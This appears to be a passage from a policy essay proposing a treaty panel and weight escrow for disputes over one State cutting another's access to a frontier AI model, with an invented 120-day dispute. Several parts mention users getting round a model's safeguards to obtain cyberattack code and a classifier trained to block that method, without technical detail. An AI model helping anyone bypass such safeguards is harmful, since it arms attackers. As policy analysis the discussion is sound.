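For hosted access, the list could require the custodian to keep the developer's safeguards running and log requests. After a handover, the operator would have to keep the weights on approved machines and let inspectors check them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips in tamper-proof enclosures, with a separate processor that enforces agreed rules. The chips could encrypt weights so that only certain other chips of the same kind can decrypt them. If such chips existed and worked, a handover would be much less risky,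 because the operator could run the model but not copy it to other machines.

Without reliable hardware to enforce them, the conditions after a handover are mostly promises. For a model that could do severe harm, the two States should agree at the deposit that State B can never receive more than hosted access. The only questions left for stage two would then be how long that access lasts and who pays for it.

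### An invented dispute, from day 0 to day 120

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | State A makes the developer suspend State B's access. It says that accounts in State B got round the safeguards and obtained code for a cyberattack. No other country loses access. |
| 1 | State A sends its notice. State B calls the suspension political pressure over its planned tax on foreign technology companies, and applies to the panel. The custodian freezes the weights. |
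| 3 | The panel's president restores limited access for State B's hospitals and power grid. |
| 5 | The panel asks two experts to test the alleged method on the custodian's copy. |
| 11 | State A files its evidence but withholds the intelligence that it says identifies the account holders. |
| 13 | The experts report that the method works, but that two free models produce the same code. |
| 15–16 | The panel holds its hearing. |
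| 20 | State A offers to restore access with a stricter classifier if State B withdraws its application. State B refuses. |
| 24 | State A's parliament makes it illegal to run the model for State B. |
| 30 | The panel gives its stage one ruling. |
| 32 | State B posts the security, and the custodian opens access. |
| 120 | The panel gives its stage two ruling. |

State B can easily prove that it lost access. During the June cutoff, the software developer Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a short test message about once a minute. His log shows an answer at 9:57 pm Eastern time and an error at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the government's letter arrived. State B could run a similar test all year.

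On day 30 the panel finds it plausible that the suspension was wrongful, because State A cut off only State B even though anyone in the world could use the same method, and attackers can get the same code from free models. In State A's favour, the method does work and the accounts were in State B, so the panel orders the custodian to block the method while it runs the model. State A's offer of day 20 does not end the case because it was conditional on withdrawal, and the law of day 24 has no effect because it came after the filing.

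The panel sets the security at US$32 million and shows how it calculated the figure. State B used to pay the developer US$4 million a month, so the 90 days to the end of stage two come to about US$12 million. The other US$20 million is the deposit against misuse that the treaty sets for a model of this kind.

The ruling leaves open who controlled the accounts, whether the tax was the real reason for the suspension, and whether State A broke the treaty. State B has its service back but has no right to the weights. The panel would probably have refused the application if the experts had found that no free model could produce the code and State A had shown that the accounts belonged to State B's own government.

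In stage two, State B produces a letter in which State A's trade minister links access to the tax. State A shows that a contractor for State B's defence ministry opened the accounts. The panel thinks the suspension was probably wrongful but is not highly confident, so State B keeps its hosted access and the weights stay in escrow. Many real disputes would probably end this way, with some truth on both sides, and handovers would be rare. But State A still fails to put much pressure on State B, which had most of its service back after a month.

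### Thirty days without a critical service

A hospital that relies on a model cannot wait a month for access to it. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), access to American AI may be critical for many international companies, and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June order.

The president's order on day 3 is meant to deal with this. State B would list its critical services in advance and post security for them, and the president, acting alone, could restore their access within 48 hours of an application. The full panel would then review the order if either State asked. Similarly, under the ITLOS Rules, a five-judge chamber can order interim measures when too few judges are available, and a State then has 15 days to ask the full Tribunal for a review.

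If the security incident is real, the president's order might restore the attackers' access. The order should therefore cover only named institutions whose staff the custodian has already vetted. The United States did something similar on 26 June, when it let certain American organisations that operate critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, four days before it lifted the restrictions on both models.

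This does not fully answer the objection. The custodian would have to keep expensive computers idle for an emergency that might never come, and the hospital would still have no model for about three days. A service that can't stop for three days needs a second supplier, whatever the treaty provides.

### Can experts check a security claim in a month?

Technical evidence can also take longer than 30 days, particularly when a government will not share it. The events of June are somewhat encouraging, though. Anthropic says it spent about two weeks reviewing the report behind the order with the government and Amazon, whose researchers wrote it. It found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. It also trained a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of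 cases.

That is the company's own account, and the company had a strong incentive to finish quickly. A panel's experts would know the model less well and might have to work without the developer. But the stage-one question, whether a particular method gives users something they could not get elsewhere, is narrow enough to test in days. Anthropic and its partners are drafting a scale that rates the severity of such methods by how much a method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The panel could use a scale like this, preferably one that someone other than the developers had approved.

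Experts can't test a claim about what a government knew or wanted. After the June order, a White House adviser said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The company did not mention a refusal in its account. A panel would need witnesses and documents to resolve a conflict like that, and it might not get them even by day 120. In that case the weights stay in escrow, because wrongly holding them is safer than wrongly releasing them.

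### Tactical filings, and tactical cutoffs

The low threshold in stage one makes weak cases tempting to file, for example to gain leverage in an unrelated negotiation. State B's gain is limited, because a win in stage one only restores its previous service, at the old price and with a deposit at risk. Ten applications in 25 years suggest that flag States have not filed many weak cases with the Tribunal, but this is poor evidence here because most of those ships were worth far less than a frontier model.

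An early filter for abusive claims would not help much. The Rules of ITLOS let the judges dismiss such claims at the outset in certain disputes about coastal States' rights, but the two sides can have up to 60 days to argue about it, twice as long as all of stage one. It would be simpler to make a State that loses in stage one pay the costs, and to let it apply again over the same suspension only if it has new facts. The Tribunal already requires new facts when a State renews a rejected request for interim measures.

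Under the stage two standard, State B would also be unlikely to win the weights by provoking a suspension, because State A could then point to a real breach of the terms.

State A has its own tactics, which may be harder to stop. It could suspend access for 20 days, restore it just before the ruling and suspend it again a month later. Because a late offer does not end the case, a new suspension before day 120 would go straight back to the same panel. For longer gaps, the treaty should add up the days without service over a year, so that several short suspensions count as much as one long one.
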